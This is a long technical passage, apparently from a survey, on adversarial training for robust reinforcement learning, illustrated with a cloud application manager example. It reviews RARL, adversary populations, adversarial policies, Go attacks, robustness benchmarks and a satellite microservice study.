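| 4 | Adversary | A | B | 3 |

Phase 5 is the same as phase 1, so the cycle never ends. The manager overfits to the current adversary, learning only where that adversary strikes, so the cost of 0 at the end of each of the manager's own phases does not show that it is robust.

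Placing the spare by coin flip would guarantee an average cost of 1.5, as before. If the manager picks A with probability $x$, a surge at A costs $3(1-x)$ on average and a surge at B costs $3x$. The larger of these is smallest when $x=1/2$. Alternating best responses never reach this strategy, because a fixed placement beats the coin flip against any adversary that favours one data centre.

Real training is less abrupt because neural networks change their policies gradually. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves, for an idealised version of its driving game, that alternating updates converge to the equilibrium if regularisation keeps both players from switching outright to a best response. Without such safeguards, alternating updates can fail even on very simple problems.

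### An unstable loop in a simple control problem

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL's alternating updates on linear-quadratic problems, a standard test case in control theory. With a single state variable, such a problem has the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad c_t=Qx_t^2+R_u u_t^2-R_w w_t^2$$

Here $x$ is the state, measured as the system's distance from its target, $u$ is the protagonist's input, $w$ is the adversary's disturbance and $c$ is the cost of one step. The protagonist learns to lower the total cost and the adversary learns to raise it. The last term penalizes the adversary for its disturbance, as in the H-infinity game. Both players react in proportion to the state, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so learning only adjusts the numbers $K$ and $L$. Each step multiplies the state by $A-BK-CL$.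 The state shrinks to zero if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if it is outside that range.

In the paper's example, the multiplier is $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The equilibrium is at about $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, where the multiplier is 0.36. If training starts at $K=-4.6$ with no disturbance, the multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. But once the program freezes $K$ and lets the adversary learn, $L$ keeps rising, and the system is unstable when $L$ is above about 2.47. The adversary has no best response to this $K$ because it can always raise the cost further.

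A more cautious starting point does not solve the problem. At $K=-6.6$ the adversary does have a best response, $L=-2.56$, and the system stays stable. The protagonist then updates with $L$ frozen at that value. Its cost per step is $(K^2-12.6)\,x^2$, which is negative when $K$ is between −3.55 and 3.55. The adversary's disturbance grows with the state, so a larger state increases the adversary's penalty, which is subtracted from the protagonist's cost. The protagonist therefore learns to exploit this particular adversary by moving $K$ towards −2.92, where the multiplier reaches 1, the system loses stability and the total cost falls without limit.

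An application manager might learn something similar if it were rewarded for an attacker's expenses, because provoking attacks would then increase its reward.

The researchers' remedy is a double loop. Before every small update of the protagonist, the adversary trains until it finds its best response. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium if the steps are small enough and the first controller can already withstand its worst adversary. The proof covers linear systems rather than neural networks, and the method takes a lot of computation because each update of the protagonist requires a full round of adversary training. For an application manager, a cautious rule such as always running four replicas might work as the first controller.

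### Training against several adversaries

Another remedy is to train against several adversaries at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when there is no wind. A robot trained in both winds has to walk carefully instead.

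Their method, RAP, starts with $n$ adversaries whose networks have different random parameters. For each run, the program picks one of them at random. It updates the protagonist after all runs and each adversary only after its own:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi_\theta,\nu_{\phi_i})$$

Here $\theta$ is the protagonist's parameters and $\phi_i$ is the parameters of adversary $i$. The adversaries add a limited disturbance to the robot's actions, as in Tessler and colleagues' noise variant.

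The spare-replica example shows how training against a population of adversaries can make a manager more robust. Suppose the manager may rent a second spare for 1 per interval. Against a single adversary that always hits A, one spare at A is enough, so the manager has no reason to rent another. If one adversary hits A in half of the runs and another hits B in the other half, misses cost a manager with one spare an average of 1.5 per interval. A second spare prevents every miss for 1 per interval, so the manager rents it. It is then safe against any adversary that can cause only one surge at a time.

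Training against several adversaries can fail in two ways. First, the method doesn't force the adversaries to differ. Two of them might both attack one target, then both move to another once the manager defends the first. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting parameters and noisy updates to keep the adversaries different, and found this sufficient in their experiments. Second, a manager with a memory could wait for the first surge, recognise which adversary it is facing, and move its only spare resource to where that adversary attacks. This works against the adversaries it knows but fails against one that switches targets. The agents in the study had no memory of this kind.

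To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues paired each finished agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own adversary and very poorly against the others. Agents trained against three did well in both cases. This is good evidence that a single adversary is not enough. It is weaker evidence that three are enough, because the borrowed adversaries had trained against other agents and had not learned to exploit this agent's weaknesses. The adversaries in a group of three may also be weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because each gets only a third of the training runs.

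They address this second worry by testing under changed physical conditions. On versions of the Hopper robot with altered friction, the mean score was 472 after ordinary training, 913 with one adversary and 1,598 with three. Adding adversaries made much less difference on the two other robots. Hopper's results improved up to three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because each additional adversary leaves less training for the others.

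### New adversaries against a finished policy

A stricter test, which Littman used on his soccer-playing agents, is to freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it alone. If the adversary wins, the policy has a weakness, but a loss could mean either that the policy is robust or that the adversary trained badly.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new adversaries against already trained victims in contests between simulated robots. The victims had learned by *self-play*, in which an agent trains against older versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million steps. The new adversaries trained for 20 million steps. They could observe the victims' actions but could not see inside the victims' networks.

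In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the new adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so it had been falling in response to what it observed. But a runner that couldn't observe its opponent lost 78% of games against the normal blocker. A manager faces the same trade-off with any reading that outsiders can influence, such as the mix of incoming requests. The reading is useful in ordinary conditions but also gives an attacker a way to steer the manager.

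The obvious defence is to retrain the victim against the adversary that beat it. This cut that adversary's wins to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. One retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker's share of wins still rose to 57%. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retraining did not converge for agents that share a map with three hostile ones, and that it worsened the agents' performance when nobody attacked them.

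Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, but they used a different tactic, lying down where the runner would trip over them. Retraining had apparently removed the original weakness and left others, so the researchers still consider repeated retraining promising.

### Attacks on agents built to resist them

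The victims in those contests had never trained against an opponent designed to confuse them. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, attacked agents that had trained for robustness to false readings. Their attackers, called IMAP, get a bonus for exploring and so find weaknesses that earlier attackers miss. There are four versions with different bonuses. The table gives the average scores of agents trained with a learned adversary, a memory and a penalty, the combination that did best in the earlier tests on Ant and HalfCheetah:

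| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Earlier learned attack | Best of four IMAP attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 3,165 | 1,585 | 1,536 |
| Walker | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,508 | 2,868 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 6,164 | 4,170 | 4,202 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,125 | 2,611 |

The strongest attack on each robot cut the score by between 25% and 53%, while random noise barely changed it. The lowest score on Ant was 2,611 in these tests, compared with 3,765 in the original tests of this training method. The two studies may score failed runs differently, since only the original tests produced negative scores, but the original results probably make the method look more robust than it is.

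The abstract gives a different figure, a reduction of 34% to 54% on four tasks. That range is for agents trained with WocaR, which optimises an estimate of the worst-case reward and uses no learned adversary. The detailed results include WocaR agents for only three robots, with reductions of 54% on Hopper, 34% on Walker and 38% on HalfCheetah.

No single version of IMAP was best everywhere, and an agent's training method did not predict which version would work against it. Among the agents in the table, one bonus exposed the weakness on Ant and a different bonus exposed the weakness on Walker. A tester who tries only one kind of attacker can therefore easily mistake a weak agent for a robust one.

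Averages over many attackers can also mislead. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 attacks and point out that an agent with a good average may still fail catastrophically against a few of them. They consider the single worst result too pessimistic for less critical uses and suggest averaging over a chosen fraction of the worst attacks instead. Such tests require a lot of computation because each finished policy needs its own attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs every attack for 1,000 episodes and describes the computation required as substantial. It also uses the attack results to choose which trained agents to report, so its published scores may somewhat overstate their robustness.

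### Nine rounds of defence in Go

More rounds of attack and defence might make a controller able to withstand new adversaries. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary played badly by normal standards, but it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

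KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from this attack to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program until it won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing as the defence. They also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

Training next alternated between the two sides for nine rounds. In each round the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat the program. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the ninth won 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary was trained without access to the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the program's training compute. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512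 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, but they varied details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it, which a human player can easily handle. The program had learned to defend against particular rings rather than rings in general. Changing the type of neural network did not help either, since a program built on a transformer lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

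The Go result suggests that a few rounds of retraining may teach a manager to handle only the surges it has met. It might handle surges that last ten intervals but fail on ones that last fifteen. But choosing how many replicas to run is much simpler than playing Go. In the running example, always running four replicas is safe against every load the adversary can set, so it is also safe against a new adversary. The danger grows with the number of readings and commands, because more of the manager's behaviour then depends on how its network generalises.

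Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing.

### Attacks on readings and actions together

A new adversary may also combine kinds of disturbance that appeared only separately in training. Suppose a manager with two replicas at a load of 400 sends a command to add two more, and the next reading still shows two. The manager should repeat the command if readings are always current, since the command must have failed, and wait if commands always work, since the reading must be old. If both can go wrong, it cannot tell which has happened. Repeating the command after an old reading gives six replicas,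 which cost 2 too much, while waiting after a failed command costs 4 too much. Training on either disturbance alone would not teach the manager the right rule for this case, which is to repeat the command if the probability that it failed is above 1/3.

In *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Erdem and Üre (2025) trained agents on three simulated control tasks, some against changes to their actions and others against changes to their readings. They then exposed each group to the attacks the other had trained against. Performance fell with a few exceptions, so robustness to one kind of attack did not reliably carry over to the other.

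They also trained agents against an adversary that attacks both channels. A simple version of this adversary concentrated on the readings. In their method, ASA-PPO, the adversary first chooses the false readings and then takes them into account when it chooses how to disturb the action, which leads to a better balance. The scores below are averages over 20 episodes under this balanced attack, with the score without an attack in brackets:

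| Agent trained against | Pendulum | Finger | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | 793 (930) | 17 (917) | 880 (921) |
| Changed readings | 441 (929) | 12 (975) | 720 (909) |
| Both, balanced | 922 (932) | 798 (886) | 915 (908) |

On Finger, where the agent has to spin an object, both agents with one-sided training failed almost completely. The results in the last row are less impressive than they look, because those agents had trained against the same kind of adversary, while the balanced attack was new to the agents in the first two rows. It was therefore a level 3 test for the first two groups and closer to level 1 for the third. The paper does not report testing the finished ASA-PPO agents against an attacker trained from scratch to beat them, and other studies suggest that such an attacker would lower their scores. The agents with mixed training also coped worse than the others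 with extreme changes to the robots' mass and damping, so protection against two kinds of attack did not make them robust in general.

### Is the test too harsh?

An operator might reply that a new adversary is harsher than anything the service will encounter, because nobody will ever train one against their application manager.

This is mostly right for accidental faults, because a disk fails regardless of what the manager has learned. Disturbances that nobody had optimised also did little harm in the experiments. Random noise hardly affected the agents in the IMAP table, and Gleave and colleagues found that opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in most of their contests, though they won up to half in a penalty shootout. Preparing for a deliberate attack can also make a manager worse at handling accidental surges. If 90% of surges hit data centre A by chance,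 a spare that always stays at A incurs a penalty of 0.3 per interval for misses, while placing it by coin flip still incurs 1.5.

Very strong adversaries can also spoil training, as in the highway task. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that this is a particular risk for systems that are hard to stabilise, where learning a powerful attack is easier than learning a stable policy. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the attack in critical states to keep the task solvable. In testing, too, a low score under an attack is not evidence of a flaw if no manager could have withstood that attack.

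Accidental conditions can still cause harm. Suppose a manager fails badly under a combination of readings that comes up by chance once in a million intervals. At one interval a minute, this will occur about once every two years on a single service, but about every 17 hours at a company that runs the same manager on 1,000 services. Some conditions also respond to the manager's actions, though without malice. Customers retry failed requests, and a second learned manager on the same machines adapts to what the first one does. Both could drive the first manager into states that independent faults would almost never produce.

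The reply fails for attackers who gain from the damage, because they choose their traffic according to how the manager behaves. They may not need to train anything. In the Kubernetes experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, bursts timed by a simple rule more than doubled the bill. Using a known attack can also take much less work than finding it. A computer found the ring attack in Go, but one of the researchers behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) then learned to carry it out by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

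Training a new adversary against a live service would be slow. The adversaries in the robot contests needed 20 million steps. At one decision a minute, that would take 38 years, and the attacker would have to pay for the traffic throughout. An attacker with a copy of the manager could practise in a simulator instead. That is a realistic threat for a commercial product that anyone can buy, but less so for a manager that one company trains and keeps to itself.

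An operator can account for these differences by letting the new adversary control only the traffic, charging it a realistic price for that traffic, and giving it no more practice than a real attacker could get. A manager that loses to such an adversary has a weakness worth fixing, even if its operator has little reason to worry about an adversary that can also rewrite every reading.

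## Whether adversarial training helps when the environment itself changes

Most changes in a manager's environment after deployment are accidents or routine maintenance. For example, a new release of an application may need more processor time per request, or the cloud provider may move the service to slower machines. Nobody chooses these changes to make the manager fail, so they are usually milder than an attack, but the adversary in training may never have produced anything like them. The experiments closest to this situation use simulated robots and games.

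### RARL's tests with changed mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues trained their robots with standard mass and friction, then changed those values and tested the policies without further training. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared RARL with ordinary training using the same learning algorithm. The adversary had pushed the robots during training but had never changed their mass or friction, so these are level 3 tests.

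RARL policies kept a higher average reward than ordinary policies as the mass moved away from its standard value. When the friction changed, the ordinary policies' reward fell sharply, while the RARL policies' reward fell less. When both changed at once, RARL did better at most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two robots shown. The researchers left the swimming robot out of these tests because changes in mass hardly affect it, and left pole-balancing out of the friction test because friction plays no part in it.

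They published these results as graphs without figures, so the size of the gain is hard to state. It is also hard to tell how much of it is robustness, because a policy that starts from a higher score can stay ahead even if it declines just as fast. The scores of the best policies without any disturbance were:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
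| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but no higher on the other three tasks. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on every task except pole-balancing, where the two methods were level. On Swimmer and Hopper, the adversary therefore seems to have made bad training runs rarer without improving the best ones. That matters most to an operator who can train only once. The comparison slightly favours RARL, because both methods trained for the same number of iterations and each RARL iteration includes extra runs for the adversary.

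### How far a push can stand in for a heavier robot

Training against pushes should prepare a robot for a heavier body only up to a point. Hopper's standard torso has a mass of 3.53 kg, so making it 10% heavier adds 3.5 newtons of weight, and making it 40% heavier adds 13.9. In the version of RARL that Chen and colleagues built for their benchmark, the adversary can push Hopper with up to 5 newtons, enough to imitate a torso about 14% heavier while the robot stands still. Imitating the same torso during hopping takes more force, because the extra mass also resists acceleration. The estimate is also rough because the adversary pushes the foot rather than the torso.

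The same limit applies to an application manager that learned to run four replicas against loads of 200 to 400. Suppose a new release needs 50% more work per request. A load of 200 now takes as much work as 300 did before, which is within the range the adversary could produce. A load of 300 takes as much work as 450 did, which is outside that range. Four replicas then leave about 33 requests a second unserved, and the cost is 5 instead of 4.

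A level 3 change can be as easy to handle as a level 1 change if the adversary could have produced the same effect by other means and the manager's readings look the same. A request counter would not show the extra work caused by a new release. A manager that instead measured the work waiting to be done would treat the release as a rise in load.

### Domain randomisation and the choice of measure

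An operator who expects slower machines or heavier requests could simply include them in training through domain randomisation. Whether this beats an adversary depends on the measure, as the running example shows. Suppose one manager trains at a constant load of 200, one at loads drawn evenly from 200 to 400, and one against an adversary that can choose any load in that range. Each settles on the number of replicas that costs least in its own training:

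| Training | Replicas | Cost at load 200 | Average cost, 200 to 400 | Worst cost, 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant load | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Random load | 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Adversary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each manager does best on the measure it trained for, so a paper can make any of the three methods look best by reporting only the column for that method's measure.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) measured both average and worst-case performance in *RRLS*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. They compared five methods, all built on the TD3 learning algorithm, on five simulated robots, training for five million steps from ten random starts. They then ran each policy on a grid of environments in which three physical properties varied together over wide ranges. On HalfCheetah, for example, friction ran from 0.1 to 4.0, compared with a standard value of 0.4.

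The strongest method in the worst case was M2TD3, whose adversary sets the masses and the friction directly instead of pushing the robot. The scores below are scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Noise added to actions by an adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
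| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

RARL improved the worst case and lowered the average. On HalfCheetah, its worst score was −212, compared with −546 for ordinary training, but a robot with either score is useless. Its average score was 207, compared with 2,351 for ordinary training and 6,170 for domain randomisation. RARL had a better worst case than domain randomisation on two robots, Ant and HumanoidStandup, but the HumanoidStandup results varied too much between training runs for the difference to be meaningful.

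The second row shows results for Tessler and colleagues' method of mixing the adversary's action with the agent's. It often beat ordinary training in their own tests with changed masses, but here it did worse on both measures.

For domain randomisation and M2TD3 these were level 1 tests, because both had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction. The noise method faced level 3. RARL's level is uncertain because the paper describes its adversary as applying forces, but the benchmark's software also lets such an adversary change masses and friction, and the paper does not make clear which version it tested. If the adversary applied forces, RARL faced a harder test, which may explain much of its deficit. Either way, an operator who knows which properties will vary should include them in training. These results suggest that choosing their values at random gives a better average, while letting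 an adversary choose them gives a better worst case.

RARL also learned slowly. Its score on the walking robot settled only towards the end of the five million steps, so longer training might have helped. An operator with a fixed computing budget would still do better with domain randomisation.

RARL did better in tests by Reddi and colleagues, where its average under changed physical conditions was about 10% above that of ordinary training. These are level 3 results, since the adversaries applied forces and the tests changed properties such as mass and friction. The study used a different learning algorithm, tasks and ranges of change from *RRLS*, and any of these could explain why RARL raised the average here but lowered it in *RRLS*. Vinitsky and colleagues also found a gain at level 3, on Hopper with altered friction. A disturbance adversary therefore helps in some settings, but not reliably.

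### Larger changes and more methods

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) widened the range of tests to readings, actions, physics and rewards, but according to Chen and colleagues it evaluated only four robust methods. Their own main comparison covers 14 robust methods, half of which use a learned adversary, and six ordinary ones. The robust methods led at every level of change, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a strong reference policy. Their lead was 10.3 points under the mildest changes and smallest, at 5.1 points, under the largest, when an operator would need it most.

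Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation did best when the physics changed. On the running and hopping robots, it trained with gravity, body and motor strength varying by only 10% either way, but the tests went up to 40%, so its lead extends to level 2. It also did best when commands arrived late, which is a level 3 result because its training included no such delays.

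Part of this lead may come from the underlying learning algorithm, since the randomised agents used SAC while the RARL agents used PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues point out that the results reflect the strength of the base algorithm as well as the robust method. They gave methods with the same base algorithm the same training budget, which was one million steps for SAC and two million for PPO and TRPO.

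An agent with a memory and a penalty for sensitivity, trained against false readings, did best when readings or actions were disturbed. Its success with disturbed actions is an unexpected gain at level 3, given that it was trained against false readings. Erdem and Üre found that protection against false readings mostly failed to carry over to changed actions, but they tested stronger attacks. This agent trained for about five million steps, more than twice as long as the ordinary PPO agents and the RARL agents, which may explain some of its lead over them.

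A good score can also hide a serious failure. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer under changed friction, masses and delays. Domain randomisation and a method with an explicit safety limit both succeeded in 99.6% of attempts. The method with the safety limit kept the strain on the arm's joints within the allowed level in 84% of attempts, while domain randomisation never did. Likewise, an application manager whose score leaves out cost could keep response times low by renting far more machines than its owner can afford.

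None of these experiments reaches level 4, but one set of tests used measurements from a real robot as a guide. That robot carried out commands 83 milliseconds late, which corresponds to the second of the four test levels. The two harsher levels exceeded anything measured on the robot.

### A RARL variant that spares the robot when it is about to fall

RARL's weak averages may partly come from an adversary that spends its time knocking down a robot that is already falling. The method of Wu and colleagues, called RACER, addresses this by adding a risk term to the adversary's reward. If $r$ is the protagonist's reward, the adversary receives

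$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\bigl(r+R(s)\bigr),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i\beta_iR_i(s_i)$$

Each $R_i$ is zero while one feature of the robot's state, such as the height of its torso, is on the safe side of a threshold, and grows as the feature moves past that threshold. The adversary loses reward whenever the robot is in danger, which encourages weaker attacks in those states. Training also adjusts the weights $\beta_i$. In a trial with a walking robot, weaker attacks in risky states led to higher and steadier scores than attacks that ignored risk, while stronger attacks in those states made training unstable.

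The second change discourages disagreement between the two networks that estimate values. If their estimates for the same state and action are $q_0$ and $q_1$, the method adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

to their training loss. Here $S$ is the average size of the estimates, $\delta$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The networks may still differ, and the penalty leaves small differences almost untouched.

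The tests changed properties such as mass, friction and joint damping and used no adversary, so they belong to level 3. The table gives average scores over all the changed conditions and five random starts. The first column is the method of Reddi and colleagues, on which RACER builds:

| Task | Without the additions | RACER, $\lambda=0.001$ | RACER, $\lambda=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 214 | 205 | 264 |
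| Hopper-Stand | 93 | 88 | 132 |
| Cheetah-Run | 233 | 221 | 241 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 295 | 285 | 301 |

With a penalty of 0.0001, the gains were 23% and 42% on the first two tasks and 2% to 3% on the others. The 42% gain, on Hopper-Stand, is very uncertain because the standard deviation was larger than the score. A penalty of 0.01 also raised the score, by 31% on Hopper-Stand and by 1% to 3% on the other tasks, but 0.001 lowered it on all four. A real effect would probably change more smoothly with the penalty, so chance may account for part of the improvement. The researchers also report their main results at 0.0001, the setting that did best on these same tests.

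RACER scored higher than the other adversarial methods against newly trained adversaries too, though by less than a point on the pole-balancing task. The risk term looks useful for application managers because a designer can often name the signs of danger, such as a long queue or a rising share of failed requests. It would not help with dangers the designer didn't think to include.

### Evidence that adversarial training can make policies worse

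Ezgi Korkmaz's studies reach the opposite conclusion from RARL's tests, but they concern a different kind of training. Her agents play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and the adversarially trained ones learned to withstand tiny worst-case changes to those pixels. A procedure calculates these changes from the agent's own network, so no second agent learns to attack. Some of the training methods are *certified*, meaning they use a mathematical bound on how far any permitted change to the input can move the network's output.

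Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for the smallest changes to the image that would alter an agent's decision. For adversarially trained agents, these changes formed broader, more gradual patterns than they did for ordinary agents. The training apparently made the agents less sensitive to fine-grained noise and relatively more sensitive to changes across large parts of the screen.

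Broad changes are common even without an attacker. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the agents' input images, for example by changing the brightness, blurring them or rotating them slightly. Agents with ordinary training handled these changes better than adversarially trained agents. These are level 3 tests because the adversarial training had covered only small changes to individual pixels. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes more generally that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

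Protecting a manager against one kind of error can expose it to another. Suppose, for example, that the true load is either 200 or 400, and the manager runs two replicas when the reading is below some threshold and four when it is above. A threshold of 300 tolerates errors of nearly 100 in either direction, so it is the natural choice against an adversary that can shift the reading either way. A threshold of 250 resists that adversary less well. But if a software update makes the monitoring miss 30% of requests, a load of 400 reads as 280. The manager with the threshold of 300 then keeps two replicas and incurs a loss of 8, while the one with the threshold of 250 runs four and incurs a loss of 4.

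The size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Chen and colleagues tested a robot model that works from camera images, without any adversarial training. Blur altered the images by only 13% and cut the model's performance to a third. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Under a budget that limits only the distance between the true input and the false one, the brightness change would count as the more serious threat.

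Korkmaz's results are a warning mainly about managers trained to ignore small errors in their readings. They have little relevance to an adversary that sets the load or stops machines, because it changes what happens to the service and leaves the readings correct. They also don't show that training against false readings always does harm. In the robot benchmark, the agent that did best under disturbed readings and actions had been trained against such disturbances, and its readings were positions and speeds rather than pixels. An application manager also receives a list of measurements, so the robot results are somewhat closer to its situation than Korkmaz's.

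### Delays and combined changes

Pushes and false readings imitate late commands poorly, because the effect of a delay depends on what the agent does while it waits. Chen and colleagues delayed commands to the Hopper robot by one or two steps of 8 milliseconds each. Their strongest robust agents, which had not trained with delays, lost about two thirds of their score on Hopper. Changes to the physics did even more damage, and all the changes together did more than any one alone. On both robots tested, the combined changes reduced scores to less than half their normal level.

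A manager that has trained against one disturbance at a time may do poorly when several occur together. A migration to a new data centre can bring slower machines, later readings and longer start-up times on the same day. The manager might handle each change alone, but a delay of two intervals matters more when the replicas are also slow, because the backlog grows faster while the manager waits.

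The direct remedy is to train with delays, as Huang and colleagues did in their lunar-landing game. Their test delays were within the range the adversary could use in training, so the tests belong to level 1. Even so, every method scored poorly at delays of more than four steps. Some delays may be too long for any policy to land the craft, in which case no choice of adversary would help.

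## Experiments on cloud services, networks and power grids

The experiment closest to adversarial training of an application manager is in *Microservice Deployment in Space Computing Power Networks via Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It simulates satellites that analyse images of the Earth on board instead of sending the raw images to the ground. The software consists of microservices, small programs that each do one step of the work, such as encoding an image. The manager decides how many copies of each microservice to run on each satellite. Demand is uncertain because an earthquake or a forest fire can cause a sudden rush of requests.

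Some of the programs contain AI models with files larger than 4 GB, which would take too long to move between satellites, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent places each of these programs once, in the first stage. The adversary is used only in the second stage, when another agent places the lighter programs again in every time slot.

### A satellite manager and its adversary

Every region has a forecast number of requests for each time slot. The adversary may add or remove up to $\Phi$ requests in each region. With six regions and $\Phi=2$, it has $5^6=15{,}625$ options per slot. For each program in turn, the manager chooses the number of copies for each satellite. Neither agent knows what the other has chosen for that slot.

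In simplified notation, the manager's total reward over a run is

$$R=\sum_t\left(m_t-c_1C_t\right)-c_2\sum_t C_t-c_3Q$$

Here $m_t$ is a bonus for placements that fit on the satellites, minus a penalty for those that don't. $C_t$ is the cost of starting and running the copies in slot $t$, $Q$ is the number of times a request takes too long, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive weights. In each slot, the adversary receives the negative of the manager's reward. The penalty for slow requests arrives only after the last slot, which may make it hard for both agents to learn which slot caused it.

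Yu and colleagues want the manager to avoid both overload and waste, but the adversary's reward gives it little reason to expose waste. The cost $C_t$ depends on the number of copies, not the number of requests. Once the manager has placed its copies, removing requests can't lower the manager's reward, so the adversary should usually add the maximum number of requests in every region. A fixed rule could do the same without learning. An adversary that maximised regret would also have a reason to create quiet periods, because the manager's idle copies would then cost more than the best placement.

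The two agents take turns training, as in RARL. The paper also argues that their game has an equilibrium. It treats all the manager's placements in a slot as one action, which is valid because the adversary does not act between them. Each slot is then a finite zero-sum game in which both agents may choose at random, and every such game has an equilibrium. One step of the paper's proof relies on a result that already assumes the equilibrium exists, but the theorem is standard.

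This argument treats each slot separately, but the slots are linked, because starting a new copy costs money and keeping one from the previous slot avoids that charge. The linked game is also finite, so it has an equilibrium, but the best strategies might depend on what happened in earlier slots. The proof does not show that alternating training finds the equilibrium, and the simple games in earlier sections show that it can fail to do so.

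### What the satellite tests covered

The main tests used six satellites, two programs and forecasts of up to 30 requests per region. In five slots that needed extra capacity, the manager trained at $\Phi=2$ deployed more copies than one trained without an adversary, and it served more requests in every slot. In four slots that needed less capacity, it deployed fewer copies. The second result is harder to explain, because the manager can recognise a quiet slot in advance only if its readings already show the lower demand, and then an ordinary learned manager could recognise it too.

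The disturbances were fairly mild. At $\Phi=2$, the adversary can change total demand by at most 12 requests, which is 14% to 44% of the totals in these slots, whereas a surge in the running example doubles the load.

One test apparently did go outside the training bound. Yu and colleagues trained managers at widths of 1, 2 and 4, then tested all of them with disturbances of up to 4 requests per region. This is a level 2 test for the first two managers and a level 1 test for the third. Managers trained at larger widths served more requests but also used more copies. An operator who sets the bound too low therefore can't count on the training to prepare a manager for larger disturbances.

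Some benefit may extend past the bound. During unexpected demand, the manager trained at a width of 1 had faster response times than the one trained without an adversary, though slower than the one trained at 4. If that test also used disturbances of up to 4, the narrowly trained manager kept part of its advantage at level 2. The study did not include late readings or failed satellites, and it did not train a new adversary against the finished manager.

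The researchers also compared their manager with two rules based on the HPA. One adds a copy on any satellite with too many requests, and the other does the same with a correction for uncertain demand. At $\Phi=1$, the learned manager deployed fewer copies than either rule. The researchers suggest that the rules are too cautious, because a busy satellite can pass excess requests to others instead of starting another copy. A manager trained without the adversary could learn this too, so the comparison provides little evidence about the adversary's contribution. The comparison also counts only copies, which a manager can reduce by serving fewer requests.

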